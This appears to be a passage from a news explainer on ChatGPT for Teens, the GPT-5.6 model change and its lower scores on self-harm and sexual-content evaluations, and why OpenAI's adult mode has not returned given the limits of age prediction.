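The institute calls its before-and-after comparison a natural experiment, but ChatGPT for Teens wasn't the only change. On 6 August, OpenAI had also replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with the GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI reported at the time that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, scoring 0.901 against 0.967, though it saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model on real users. The new model may therefore have caused some of the decline the institute found, which makes it harder to judge whether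 the teen version itself made things worse.

### Adult mode in December 2026

Adult mode doesn't appear to have come back. As of early December 2026, OpenAI had announced neither a revival nor a new launch date. A September column in A Crítica describes the old project and its repeated delays, although its headline, about ChatGPT considering an option for adult content, could be read as referring to a new one.

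OpenAI was also still blocking erotica for adults over the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the model it replaced at avoiding disallowed sexual content, scoring 0.914 against 0.970 on difficult prompts. OpenAI responded that it uses a safeguard outside the model to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users of any age. It sets stricter limits for users it believes may be under 18.

For now, that safeguard also covers minors whom the system has missed. To revive adult mode, OpenAI would have to lift it for at least some of the accounts it classifies as belonging to adults. If OpenAI chose those accounts by age prediction alone, the accounts whose users kept saying they were 13 would have qualified.
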